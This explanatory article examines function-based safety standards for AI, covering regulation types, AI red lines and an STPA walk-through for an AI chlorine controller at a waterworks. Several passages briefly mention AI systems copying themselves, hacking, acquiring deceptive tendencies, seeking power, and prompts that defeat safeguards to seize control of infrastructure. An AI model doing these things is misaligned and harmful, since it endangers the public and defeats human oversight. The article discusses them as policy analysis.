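# Function-based safety requirements for AI and robots: writing standards from what a system must not do in critical sectors

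## What does it mean to write an AI standard from the function a system performs?

A function-based safety standard starts from the job a machine does, such as dosing chlorine into drinking water or placing trades on an exchange, and sets out what the machine must not do while doing it. Many rules for artificial intelligence (AI) start instead from the size of a model or the budget of the company that trained it. Paul Wallis argued for starting from the job in *Robots, AI, and an undefined future*, an op-ed published by the online news outlet Digital Journal on 21 March 2026.

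The op-ed argues that defining robots by function gives a better idea of how far the technology has gone, because the humanoids people long pictured are now only one kind of robot among many. It criticizes businesses for buying AI that does not work properly and for worrying about regulations that do not yet exist while neglecting obvious safeguards. Its remedy is to define AI and robots by function, which it says gives "an instant, ready-made definition of necessary quality controls and technical standards".

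Wallis lists six prohibitions: AI and robots must not crash financial markets, kill patients, crash the supply of power, food or water, or burn down "the house, the neighborhood, or the planet". He also calls for strict guidelines for human rights and privacy, proper oversight of all operations, and reliable safeguards with instant remediation wherever an AI or robot operation needs them. The op-ed concludes that these requirements are obvious enough that a four-year-old would not need them explained.

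This short opinion piece has no technical detail, and its list of prohibitions and safeguards includes no numerical limits, tests or named standards. Still, it makes a serious claim. Someone who knows what job a system does, and where, also knows who depends on it and what a disaster would look like for them, whatever technology the system uses. The function therefore supplies a list of things to prevent. A product that has had a standard for decades makes it easier to judge how much more of a standard the function can supply.

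### Some terms, and a pressure cooker

A *function* is the job a system does in its setting, whatever technology it uses. *Cookware* (2002), the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) standard for domestic pressure cookers, defines its product by its function, as cookware with a removable lid for cooking food with water or steam under pressure. The heat may come from a stove or from an element in the base. But the committee also had to set limits that the function does not determine. The standard covers portable cookers of up to 25 litres, with working pressures between 4 and 150 kilopascals (kPa) above the surrounding air, or roughly 4% to 150% of normal atmospheric pressure.

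A *hazard* is a state of a system that can lead to harm under foreseeable conditions. The European Union's Pressure Equipment Directive likewise applies its safety requirements for a given hazard only if the hazard exists in conditions of use that the manufacturer can reasonably foresee. In the cook's case, the harm is the burn on his arm, and the hazard is a pot still full of steam with a lid that he can twist off, which a designer can address before anyone is hurt. Most items on the op-ed's list are harms. For example, the prohibition on killing patients does not specify which states of which machine come before a patient's death.

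A *technical standard* is a published document with requirements precise enough for someone else to check. Standards from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) set out requirements first, then matching methods for testing or checking them. A standard is not binding by itself, and making it compulsory often takes a law. For example, the Government of India's *Domestic Pressure Cooker (Quality Control) Order, 2020* required cookers to conform to the Indian Standard and carry its mark under a licence from the Bureau of Indian Standards (BIS).

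*Quality control* is the routine checking of products against the standard. For Indian cookers, this is done under a "scheme of inspection and testing", which BIS changed in its *Revised Product Manual incorporating SIT and Grouping Guidelines for IS 2347* (2024). Quality control depends on a technical standard, because an inspector needs something to compare the cooker with, but the op-ed does not distinguish between the two.

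*Oversight* commonly means either a person who watches a system and can step in, or an authority that watches a firm. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter from a report on high-hazard industries, says the authority can require permits or licences before work starts, inspect and audit while it goes on, or wait for complaints and accidents and then punish violators. "Proper oversight of all operations" could refer to any of these.

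### Design, outcome, process

Coglianese and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation*, a study of food safety, industrial safety and environmental rules, distinguishes technology-based, performance-based and management-based regulation. In plainer terms, these are design rules, outcome rules and process rules. A pressure cooker sold in Europe has to satisfy all three.

A design rule prescribes what the product contains. CEN requires a pressure control device, a pressure indicator, a safety device, a decompression device and a safe opening system, and the control device must be separate from the safety device. Some requirements even specify dimensions. To keep food from blocking the steam inlet, the maker must provide either one round hole at least 3 mm wide with no inlet tube, or at least two inlets facing different ways.

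An outcome rule sets the result to reach or avoid and leaves the method open. Under outcome rules for pressure cookers, the pressure must never exceed 150 kPa while the control device is working, and an automatic locking system must keep the lid shut, by any mechanism, whenever the pressure inside is above 4 kPa. In the United States, UL's *Household Electric Cooking and Food Serving Appliances* requires that pressure cookers withstand five times their maximum design pressure, which a maker could achieve with thicker metal or a better shape.

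A process rule prescribes how the maker works. The European Union's directive on pressure equipment requires manufacturers to analyse the hazards and risks that pressure creates, and then to design and build the equipment with that analysis in mind. This obligation does not specify a particular valve or numerical limit. The Regulatory Review's *A System for Effective Rule Design* describes a similar rule for the food industry, which requires processors to assess the safety risks in their operations and draw up plans to reduce them.

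None of the three types of rule is simply better than the others. By the National Academies' account, design rules are easy to check but only indirectly related to the harm that motivated them, and they leave a firm little room to adopt a better method. Process rules suit cases where nobody can measure the outcome directly, but the regulator needs enough expertise to tell a good safety plan from a bad one. Outcome rules address the harm most directly and give firms the most freedom, but measuring the outcome can be expensive or unreliable, and firms may cheat. The Regulatory Review's *Types of Regulation* (2016) cites Volkswagen, which rigged its cars' emission systems so that vehicles in breach of the federal limits passed the tests. Outcome rules for AI carry a similar risk, since a system could pass the test without achieving the outcome the rule requires.

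The line between design and outcome is also less sharp than it sounds. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, uses an example from a 1988 court case to show that a rule that a driver must be able to see in the dark differs little from a rule that the car must have lights. The difference would matter if something cheaper than headlights ever did the job, because only the rule about seeing would allow it.

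Under this scheme, even the op-ed's very short list mixes different kinds of requirement. Its prohibitions are outcome rules, its demand for oversight concerns process, and its demand for built-in safeguards is closer to a design rule.

The breadth of the prohibitions matters more for the argument. The National Academies distinguish rules aimed at one pathway to a problem from rules aimed at the whole problem. A limit of 4 kPa at the moment of opening is aimed at one pathway. "Avoid a transportation accident", one of the report's examples, is aimed at the whole problem, as is every prohibition in the op-ed. Some laws contain rules this broad, such as the US Occupational Safety and Health Act, which requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious injury. But such rules work mainly through liability and penalties after something has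 gone wrong, because nobody has yet turned them into specific duties to carry out beforehand.

Punishment after the fact can still change behaviour in advance. Cleaners put out wet-floor signs partly because somebody might slip and sue. It works less well for large disasters, because firms may believe the accident will never happen to them, bankruptcy limits what they can lose, and the profit from misconduct may exceed the penalty. The National Academies warn that such punishment may be unacceptable as the only control where the harm could be catastrophic. A failed power grid or a poisoned reservoir belongs in that class. As worded, the prohibitions are therefore weakest for some of the disasters they name, and they need narrower rules beneath them.

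### The model, the company or the use

Anyone writing a rule for AI must also decide what it applies to. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) compares three options: the AI model, the company that develops it, and how it is used.

Their example of a model-based rule is SB 1047, a California bill of 2024. It covered models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, and a later amendment added a training cost of at least $100 million. Developers would have had to write safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", meaning certain outcomes with mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024. The bill used training compute as a proxy for danger, and that proxy was already becoming less reliable. Around the time of the veto, OpenAI released o1, which gained much of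 its ability from extra computing while it answered a question, and a smaller version, o1-mini. O1-mini beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, and the bill would almost certainly not have covered it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to apply the rule to the company. Their sample wording covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research and development. They reason partly that some dangers come from the company rather than the model, since a firm may guard its secrets badly or fail to notice a saboteur on its staff. American lawmakers have since taken an interest in how developers manage safety. ARI (2026) counted three states with "frontier safety framework" statutes in August 2026, where "frontier" refers to the most capable AI systems of the day.

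Function-based standards are a kind of use-based rule, meaning a rule that applies to what somebody does with a system. *How should AI be regulated?* discusses an analogy that the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng has used to defend regulating use. An electric motor is a technology that becomes an application when someone puts it in a blender, an electric car, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Ng argues that it makes more sense to regulate blenders and bombs than motors.

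The best support for the words "ready-made" comes from laws older than the technology. Diallo (2023), in *The US Must Prioritize Use-Case AI Regulation*, points to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a decades-old US law against discrimination in lending. In 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau updated its guidance under that act, stating that lenders that use algorithms must make sure their models do not discriminate and must give rejected applicants a detailed explanation. No new AI statute was necessary because the existing law already covered the new tool. This supports the op-ed, although the rule was ready-made only because legislators had written it long before. Diallo also concedes that a product falling under several agencies may face inconsistent rules.

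Use-based rules can go badly wrong when they define the use vaguely. HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems whose decisions could materially affect a consumer's access to jobs or to services such as banking and healthcare. It defined "decision" so broadly that, on Ball and Ramakrishnan's reading, a small business might have had to do an assessment because it advertised a job on social media. The functions in the op-ed are mostly easier to recognise. For example, people rarely disagree about whether a machine is running a water plant.

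Ball and Ramakrishnan's deeper objection concerns general-purpose models, which can perform many functions, most of them not fixed when the model is built. If such a model acquires a tendency to deceive people, it will probably do so in training, and the hospital or bank that later uses it will have little means of noticing. The motor analogy fails here, since a motor has no such tendencies to carry from the blender to the dialysis machine. However, the same paper sets aside narrow systems that perform specific tasks, and it accepts that some use-based rules may be warranted. The objection has little force against a controller that only doses chlorine, but a good deal more if the waterworks uses a general-purpose model for the dosing.

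Robots raise a similar difficulty. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) describes a hypothetical care home in 2036 where one humanoid robot makes beds, carries coffee and brings residents water for their pills. A limit on coffee temperature would not prevent a mix-up over the pills. The robot has several functions, so it needs several standards, and neither its shape nor its maker determines which ones.

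A rule's target and the kind of requirement it contains are separate choices. SB 1047 applied to models, but its list of critical harms resembled the op-ed's prohibitions, with a dollar figure added. HB 1709 applied to uses but required documentation of process. The function-based approach, as the op-ed describes it, applies to a use and sets requirements for outcomes. Its closest official counterpart may be the British policy of 2023, quoted in *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (Park, 2023). The government declined to assign rules or risk levels to whole sectors or technologies, and proposed to regulate according to the outcomes AI was likely to have in particular applications. Park contrasts this with the EU's AI Act, which applies a common set of requirements to high-risk systems in many fields.

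### What the op-ed leaves open

Even a simple prohibition can take a lot of work to turn into a standard. For example, a pressure cooker should not build up pressure when its lid is on crooked. The current edition of UL 136, an American standard for pressure cookers, dates from 2009, but it gained a test for crooked lids only in March 2026. According to the *Standards Update Notice* (2026) from Intertek, a testing company, the tester takes two samples of each size and type, fits the lid or the gasket in the worst position that might still let pressure build, and heats the pot. The pressure must not exceed 4 kPa. Intertek will withdraw its reports on products that nobody has checked against the revised standard by 11 March 2028. Standards also usually involve bargaining. *Engineering Rules*, a history quoted in *How should AI be regulated?*, describes them as reflecting "conflicts and compromises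 among engineers" from different firms.

The crooked-lid test settles four questions that the op-ed does not address. The first is how much harm breaks the rule. A share index falls on many ordinary days, so a rule against crashing the market needs to specify a size of fall and a length of time. Some patients die whatever the machine does, so a rule against killing them needs a point of comparison. The second is how to measure the harm, since a tester can overheat a few pots but cannot black out a country to test a grid controller. The third is who has to show that the limit holds: the developer, the operator who installs the system, or an outside laboratory. The fourth is who is responsible for a failure. When a hospital runs one company's software on top of another company's model and a patient dies, "don't kill the patients" does not settle which of the three broke the rule.

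## Why state the rule as something the system must not do?

The op-ed's six prohibitions state what must not happen rather than what a safe system would look like. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave a reason for writing rules this way in the talk *AI: What If We Succeed?* (2024). He said that it is hard to demand proof that an AI system is safe, because "safe" is too general to define. It depends on context and culture, and the border with unsafe behaviour is fuzzy. But he said some behaviours are far enough over that border to define reasonably clearly. His examples were AI systems copying themselves without permission, breaking into other computer systems, and advising terrorists on how to build biological weapons.

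Russell calls such limits red lines. Ideally, he said, they would be clear enough for a machine to detect violations. The developer would have to show before release that its system will not cross them. A detector that nobody can remove, together with an off switch, might serve as a backup.

This argument is strongest for general-purpose models. Nobody can list everything a good chatbot answer might contain, so a regulator who wants firm limits has to start with what the chatbot must not do. A single-function system's purpose supplies much of the context that Russell finds missing. An engineer can specify an acceptable range of chlorine concentrations for drinking water, and requiring the system to stay within that range is the same as forbidding it to leave. The negative wording matters more for other things the controller might do, such as closing a valve unrelated to chlorine, and it matters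 most if the controller is a general-purpose model. Prohibitions also don't ensure that the system does its job, since an idle system may break none of them.

### The burden of proof

Russell wants proof in advance, as for medicines, aircraft and nuclear power plants. A reactor's designers, for example, must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years, according to *Affirmative safety* (2024), a paper on managing the risks of advanced AI. Core damage is, roughly, overheating severe enough to harm the nuclear fuel. The regulator specifies the event and the tolerable frequency, and the applicant must supply the evidence.

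This rule is narrower than a ban on killing people who live nearby. Core damage is a hazard rather than a harm, and engineers can define it by the condition of the fuel. The tolerable frequency is also above zero. A fleet of 400 reactors that only just met the limit would have a core damage accident about once every 25 years.

*Affirmative safety* proposes the same arrangement for advanced AI. Regulators would choose categories of risk and set a threshold for each, and developers would have to show that they stay below it. The sample thresholds include 1 in 100,000 for a major security threat from AI-enabled biological weapons and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. These numbers are only illustrations, and they have no time period. A working rule would need one, because a 1 in 1,000 chance per day is a much greater risk than the same chance per century.

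The burden of proof decides whether a system can be deployed when nobody knows if it is safe. Suppose a utility wants a model to control the switches on its grid, and no one can say how the model would behave in a storm. The project can go ahead if the regulator has to prove the model is dangerous, but not if the developer has to prove it is safe.

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that the required level of safety should depend on what people need protection from, even if developers do not yet know how to reach it. It says of whether the developers of today's large language models could prove compliance with a red line that "probably they cannot", because the models' opaque inner workings make confident predictions difficult. Better analysis might not help, because the models learn by imitating people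 and a full analysis would probably show that they do cross the line. Users also look for prompts that defeat the safeguards, so a low error rate on ordinary inputs is not enough.

Russell replies that the companies are responsible for this because they chose a technology about which nobody can make high-confidence statements. He tells a mock history in which the aviation industry gives up on machines and breeds enormous birds to carry passengers. The regulator finds that the birds eat the passengers or drop them in the ocean. It asks the breeders to come back with proof of safety, but they lobby to abolish the regulation.

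The story is unfair to the breeders in one respect, since its listeners know that the alternative, aeroplanes, works. Russell's preferred alternatives include systems built from parts that engineers can analyse and machines that are uncertain about what people want and so defer to them. He conceded in 2024 that the deferential kind was not ready to replace ChatGPT. A strict burden of proof could therefore amount to a ban on general-purpose models for some time. That would be less drastic in the op-ed's sectors than elsewhere, since a waterworks, for example, can keep its existing controller if it cannot get a language model approved.

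Refusing a product is also ordinary regulatory practice. Randolph and Rotenberg (2024), in *The AI Red Line Challenge*, note that the US Consumer Product Safety Commission banned lawn darts in 1988 after a few deaths, and that the Food and Drug Administration banned powdered medical gloves. They argue that an impact assessment for an AI system has no real consequence unless "no go" is a possible result. The lawn dart ban came only after people had died. Russell instead wants the refusal to come before a product goes on sale, so he cares a great deal about who has to produce the evidence.

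### Is "don't crash the power supply" a good red line?

The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, an article to which Russell contributed, lists three properties that a red line should ideally have. The first is clarity, meaning that the forbidden behaviour is well defined and measurable. The second is obvious unacceptability, meaning that crossing the line would do severe harm and plainly violate social norms. The third is universality, meaning that the line holds across contexts, places and times. The op-ed's prohibition on crashing the power supply meets some of these criteria better than others.

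A rule against crashing the power grid is unclear as worded, because "crash" could mean a national blackout or a street without electricity for ten minutes. Most of Russell's examples are things a system either does or does not do by itself, such as copying itself to another machine. But a blackout is a state of the whole grid, and a storm, a failed transformer and a tired operator may all have contributed. A usable rule therefore also has to specify what part the AI system must have played.

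The outcome this rule prohibits is unacceptable, at least when the blackout is large. But grid operators sometimes deliberately cut off some customers to stop a wider collapse, and a controller would be right to do the same in that situation. The rule needs an exception for this, and each exception makes violations harder to recognize.

A rule against cutting off electricity is only partly universal, because outages cause much the same kind of harm everywhere but the amount people will tolerate varies. People depend on electricity nearly everywhere, yet a utility that rations it by scheduled outages cuts supply every day. An hour's outage that is a nuisance in one district may be an emergency in another that has a hospital.

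These faults do not disqualify the prohibition, because several of the World Economic Forum's own examples share them. The article says that "advising on weapons of mass destruction" is hard to define, since what counts as effective advice depends on what the user already knows and intends. Defamation and discrimination have different legal meanings in different countries. The article also says that complying with a red line should take much more than a simple filter on the system's outputs, which would certainly be true for a grid controller.

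### Forbidden uses and forbidden behaviours

Red lines can restrict either what people do with AI or what the AI system itself does. The World Economic Forum uses surveillance as an example. The EU's AI Act limits how people may use AI-based video surveillance, whereas a rule about behaviour would forbid an AI agent to spy through webcams, even when spying would help it with a user's legitimate request.

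A utility that let an AI system run the power grid without human oversight would break a rule about use, even if no outage occurred. The OECD.AI article lists operating critical infrastructure without such oversight among forbidden uses. A rule about behaviour would instead prohibit the system from blacking out a city, whether or not engineers were supervising it. The op-ed contains both kinds of rule, since its six prohibitions concern behaviour and its call for proper oversight concerns use.

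Enforcement differs too. The World Economic Forum expects authorities to enforce rules about use mostly by punishing violators afterwards, as they do with other human conduct. Authorities can also enforce rules about a system's behaviour beforehand, through design requirements, licensing or certification, because engineers can change a machine before anyone switches it on. Placing the burden of proof on developers is most useful for rules about behaviour, because a developer can present evidence about how its product behaves but can hardly prove that no customer will ever misuse it.

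Legislators have so far found it easier to ban uses of AI than system behaviours. According to Randolph and Rotenberg, the AI Act prohibits social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and predictive policing based solely on profiling. These rules mostly restrict what an employer, school or police force may do. China has a rule that is closer to a limit on the system's behaviour. According to the OECD.AI article, providers of generative AI there must demonstrate that their models will not produce prohibited content on sensitive topics. So a government can put this burden of proof on the makers of general-purpose models, although presumably it accepts weaker evidence than Russell has in mind. The Chinese example also shows that governments can use red lines for censorship as easily as for safety.

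### What the Athens participants proposed for infrastructure

In December 2025, a group of experts met in London to try to draft red lines for particular dangers, including AI control of critical infrastructure. The meeting was a closed session of the Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* reports that 76 people from 16 countries took part. They came from governments, companies, universities and civil society, and included staff of the OECD, UNESCO, national AI safety institutes and frontier AI developers.

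Participants in facilitated groups named risks that they thought nobody should ever permit, then considered whether a matching red line would be politically feasible, measurable and clearly defined. The organisers transcribed the discussions, removed the names and sorted the results into seven areas. The red lines in the report had notable support, but not full consensus. The Future Society describes the groups as curated, and it had helped to launch a campaign for red lines three months earlier. The participants' support is therefore weak evidence of how a wider public, or a less sympathetic government, would respond.

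For energy, water and finance, the participants proposed that advanced AI models should have no direct control over critical infrastructure. A model could recommend an action but could never carry it out without a human stepping in. Their main reason was that clever prompts can get around any language model's safeguards, so someone could secretly control a pumping station through the model that runs it. They also suggested that regulators should be able to trace a model's reasoning and see which software components it contains.

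The op-ed's rule forbids the blackout itself, while the Athens proposal forbids an arrangement that might lead to one. An inspector could check the Athens rule more easily, by looking for a point where the system has to wait for a person. But the same report warns, in its discussion of weapons, that it is always difficult to tell whether the human is really judging or just approving whatever appears on the screen. A control room could just as easily have that problem. The participants also noted that governments may resist strict limits if they believe that slow adoption of AI in infrastructure will cost their economies too much.

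### The Global Call and its deadline

The Future Society helped to launch the Global Call for AI Red Lines on 22 September 2025. At the launch, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, executive director of the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), gave the diplomatic argument for prohibitions. Countries that are still divided over how to use AI, he said, should "at least agree on what AI must never do" (quoted in HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity*, 2025).

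i-HLS's *Global Initiative Calls for International Agreement on AI 'Red Lines' by 2026* names the coordinators as CeSIA, The Future Society and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, and counts more than 200 signatories and 70 supporting organisations. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed, as did Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, according to CADE's *Global initiative calls for binding AI red lines by 2026*. The text of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urged governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026, with red lines that were operational and had robust enforcement. It did not list any red lines itself.

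By early December 2026 governments had no such agreement. They had issued several statements on neighbouring subjects:

- On 21 September the leaders of Norway and Finland, with those of 18 other countries and the European Commission, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It calls for mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. It also asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and convene states when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds, which it does not specify. The United States and China were not among the signatories, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported.
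- On 9 November the leaders of nine countries and the heads of nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). They promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and better sharing of information about incidents. Developers also committed to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control. The declaration contains no list of prohibited behaviours. CeSIA complained that it lacked teeth, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*.
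- On 23 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported. Even if they do so on time, it will come well after the Global Call's deadline.

American opposition makes a late success unlikely. In September President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The Athens participants had named the G20 summit of 14 and 15 December 2026 as one place to make progress on red lines, but the United States is hosting it.

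Governments have so far signed mainly process rules about testing, disclosure and reporting. This counts against Segerie's argument that they would find it easier to agree on what AI must never do than on anything else. Perhaps process rules are easier to sign because they leave the hard choices for later.

### Objections to prohibitions

A list of prohibitions covers only the harms that somebody thought of. Supporters concede this. The World Economic Forum says its red lines are not exhaustive, and The Future Society accepts that nobody can foresee every unacceptable result of a general-purpose system. They propose treating the list as a minimum and extending it as accidents and near misses reveal gaps. That works for harms from which a society can recover, but it helps little if the first accident is irreversible.

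Wording a rule around an outcome rather than an action can help a little. "Don't cut off the water" covers every way of stopping the supply, including ways nobody foresaw, while "don't copy yourself" covers only one kind of action. But the broader wording is harder to test, so the drafter must give up some coverage or some precision. Knowing the system's function makes this choice easier, because a waterworks can go wrong in fewer ways than a chatbot that takes any request from anyone.

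Absolute bans can also sacrifice benefits. Advocates quoted in CIVICUS Lens' *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation* reply that the aim is to prevent catastrophic misuse, but that doesn't settle how much benefit a particular ban would sacrifice. A better reply is that regulators can weigh harms and benefits before they set a prohibition, as they already do in other fields. The Food and Drug Administration banned powdered gloves because the risk was "unreasonable and substantial", and judging a risk unreasonable requires considering the benefits that come with it. The limit on core damage likewise allows reactors to operate.

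This reply works better for some prohibitions than for others. Nobody benefits from a national blackout, so the only burden of a rule against causing one is the effort of complying. The reply is weaker for the Athens proposal, because it forbids good actions along with bad ones. An AI system that could isolate a fault in a fraction of a second would have to wait for someone to approve, and the delay might cause the outage to spread.

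One objection is that people can agree on the phrase "red lines" and mean different things by it. Recent diplomacy supports this objection more than any other. Global Partners Digital (2026), which approaches AI from a human rights perspective, sees broad agreement on where several red lines belong: biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, predictive policing, and systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities. Russell's talk mentions none of these among its examples, which concern self-copying, hacking and biological weapons, so a government could endorse "red lines" with only one of these lists in mind.

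Even a shared prohibition may be hard to define. The OECD.AI article considers a ban on "power-seeking" by AI systems and suggests defining power-seeking as an action that leaves the system substantially more able to achieve goals in future. Under that definition, the ban might cover a grid controller that charges a large battery before the evening peak.

The article proposes that policymakers, regulators and experts first define which behaviour is definitely acceptable and which is definitely not, then work through the cases in between until few remain undecided. Only then would the burden pass to the developer. For the power supply, a flicker in one house is clearly tolerable and a day without electricity across a whole country is clearly not. A town without power for an hour, or a region without it for a minute, lies somewhere in between. The developer cannot know what it has to prove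 until someone decides whether such cases are acceptable.

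## How does a broad prohibition become a requirement that can be tested?

Engineers already have ways to turn the goal of preventing a disaster into requirements for a particular machine. One is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a form of hazard analysis, which looks for the causes of an accident before it happens. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes four steps: decide which losses to prevent, model who or what controls the system, find the commands that could lead to those losses, and work out why a person or machine might give them.

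Older methods divide a system into parts and ask how likely each part is to break. They suit pumps and valves better than software, which can cause an accident while doing exactly what its designers specified. On the Mars Polar Lander, for example, software had to shut down the descent engines at touchdown. The sensors in the legs normally gave false touchdown signals when the legs unfolded, but the software requirements did not mention this. The software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface, even though no part had broken.

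STPA attributes such an accident to a command that was wrong for the situation. This suits AI well, because an analyst can list the dangerous commands without understanding the neural network that produces them. Leveson and Thomas, who are judging their own method, report that in every comparison they cite, STPA found all the causes that the older methods found and many more.

In this imaginary example, an AI controller doses chlorine at a town's waterworks, which sends 500 cubic metres of unfiltered river water an hour into the pipes. On the way, the water passes through a 600-cubic-metre tank where the chlorine has time to act. The controller reads the flow, the temperature, the pH and the *residual*, which is the chlorine left over after some has reacted with impurities. It then sets the speed of a dosing pump, and a human operator can overrule it. One milligram per litre (mg/L) equals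 one gram per cubic metre, so a residual of 1 mg/L takes 500 grams of chlorine an hour, plus whatever the impurities use up. The legal limits in the example are those in US federal rules as of mid-2026.

### From a disaster to a command

The analysis starts with a *loss*, which is any outcome that the system's stakeholders find unacceptable. "Don't crash the water supply" covers at least two losses. The water could make people ill, or the town could have no water for drinking and fighting fires. The op-ed does not separate these losses, but they can conflict, because closing the waterworks prevents the illness but leaves the town without water.

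Next come the hazards. Under STPA, the analyst assumes the worst possible surroundings, not just foreseeable ones, and lists only states that the designers can influence. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a nuclear plant, whose engineers cannot control the wind but can control whether radioactive material gets out. Sewage in the river is therefore not a hazard of the waterworks, but these three states are:

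- Water enters the pipes with too many live germs in it.
- Water in the pipes contains too much chlorine.
- The works delivers less water than the town needs.

Leveson and Thomas advise against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard description, because the description should define what "unsafe" means. They also exclude states that the system needs in order to work. An aircraft in flight can crash, but flight is not a hazard because an aircraft has to fly. Similarly, "chlorine in the water" is not a hazard, because the controller is meant to add chlorine.

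The analyst then inverts each hazard into a safety constraint, such as "water must not enter the pipes with too many live germs in it." This constraint is narrower than the op-ed's wording, but nobody could test it yet, because "too many" has no number and the controller has no instruction to follow.

To get to an instruction, the analyst draws the system as a set of control loops. The operator supervises the controller, the controller commands the pump, the pump doses the water, and a chlorine analyser reports the residual to the controller. For each command, the analyst asks when it would produce a hazard. The answer depends on the situation as well as the command. A dose of 500 grams an hour is sensible at full flow, but if the flow drops at night to 100 cubic metres an hour and the pump keeps its speed, the same command puts 5 mg/L of chlorine into the water.

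STPA recognises four ways in which a command can be unsafe:

| How the command goes wrong | Example at the waterworks | Constraint on the controller |
|---|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | The pump stays off while water flows to the town | Dose whenever water flows to the town |
| The controller gives it in the wrong situation or the wrong amount | The dose stays at 500 grams an hour after the flow drops to 100 cubic metres an hour | Never dose more than A grams per cubic metre of flow |
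| The command comes too early, too late or out of order | The dose rises hours after the river turns cold | Raise the dose within B minutes of a fall in temperature |
| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | An emergency dose continues after the contamination has passed | End an emergency dose within C minutes of the all-clear |

Leveson and Thomas call these categories provably complete, but an analyst's list may still be incomplete, because someone who never thinks about the flow at night will not write down that case. The last step of STPA, in which analysts look for reasons a controller might give a bad command, also depends on imagination. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) presents a more formal version of this step, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps.

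A common mistake is to describe the result of a command instead of the situation that makes the command dangerous. Leveson and Thomas reject "BSCU Autobrake provides Brake command resulting in a collision" (the BSCU is an aircraft's brake control unit), but accept a version in which the brakes come on during a normal takeoff. None of the op-ed's prohibitions specify the situation that would make a command dangerous.

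### Filling in the numbers

The letters A, B and C in the table stand for numbers that STPA does not supply. Leveson and Thomas leave similar blanks in their example, where the aircraft must start slowing within "TBD" (to be determined) seconds of landing.

The US Code of Federal Regulations, which contains binding federal rules, sets a ceiling of 4.0 mg/L on residual chlorine in the pipes. It also sets a floor in *§ 141.72 Disinfection*, which says the residual in water entering the pipes cannot be below 0.2 mg/L for more than four hours.

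Programming the controller to keep the residual between 0.2 and 4.0 mg/L would not work, because the ceiling applies to an annual average. The works averages its samples for each month, and the average of the twelve monthly figures must not exceed 4.0 mg/L. If eleven months averaged 1.0 mg/L, the twelfth could average 37 mg/L without a violation. If a misplaced decimal point made the controller overdose for one day, 12,000 cubic metres of water could leave the works at 10 mg/L. With one sample a day, the average for that month would rise from 1.0 to only 1.3 mg/L.

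An annual average suits harm that builds up slowly, but a controller can make its worst mistake within hours. The Code of Federal Regulations sets a short-term limit for chlorine dioxide, another disinfectant. A waterworks that uses it must take a daily sample where water enters the pipes. If that sample is above 0.8 mg/L, and a sample taken further along the pipes the next day is too, the waterworks has committed an acute violation and must warn the public. The regulations set no such short-term limit for ordinary chlorine, so the engineer has to choose one.

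The legal minimum for chlorine applies where water enters the pipes, while the legal maximum applies at the points around the town where the works tests for bacteria. Chlorine fades as water travels, so a residual of 0.2 mg/L at the works may be gone by the far end of town. A separate rule therefore puts the works in violation if, two months in a row, more than 5% of its samples from the pipes have no detectable residual.

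Delay is another problem. The floor allows four hours, in which 2,000 cubic metres of poorly disinfected water could leave the works at full flow, so the controller must act much sooner. Water takes 72 minutes to cross the tank, so an analyser at the outlet cannot detect a wrong dose until the tank holds 600 cubic metres of wrongly dosed water. The controller therefore needs a limit on the command itself, which software can check before the pump speeds up.

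Copying the ceiling would also forbid something the law permits. A works may exceed 4.0 mg/L for as long as necessary to protect public health, for example after a pipe breaks or a storm washes contamination into the river. A controller with a 4.0 mg/L limit fixed in its code would block the extra chlorine in those emergencies.

A better limit for this waterworks might be 4 grams of chlorine per cubic metre of flow, which the controller may exceed only with the operator's approval. That allows 2,000 grams an hour at full flow but only 400 when the flow drops to 100 cubic metres an hour. Since the river water contains no chlorine, a dose within this limit cannot leave a residual above 4 mg/L. The controller might also have to alert the operator whenever the residual is more than 0.3 mg/L from its target for ten minutes. The engineer based these numbers partly on the legal figures, but also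 needed to know the tank, the pump and the river.

### Where the limits hold

A safety claim holds only under certain operating conditions. For chlorine, temperature is one of the most important, because chlorine kills germs more slowly in cold water. US rules account for this with CT, the chlorine residual in mg/L multiplied by the contact time in minutes. Tables in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 141.74 Analytical and monitoring requirements* give the CT needed to inactivate 99.9% of *Giardia*, a parasite that causes diarrhoea. With a residual of 1.0 mg/L and a pH of 7.5, the water needs 67 minutes of contact at 20 °C but 253 minutes at 0.5 °C.

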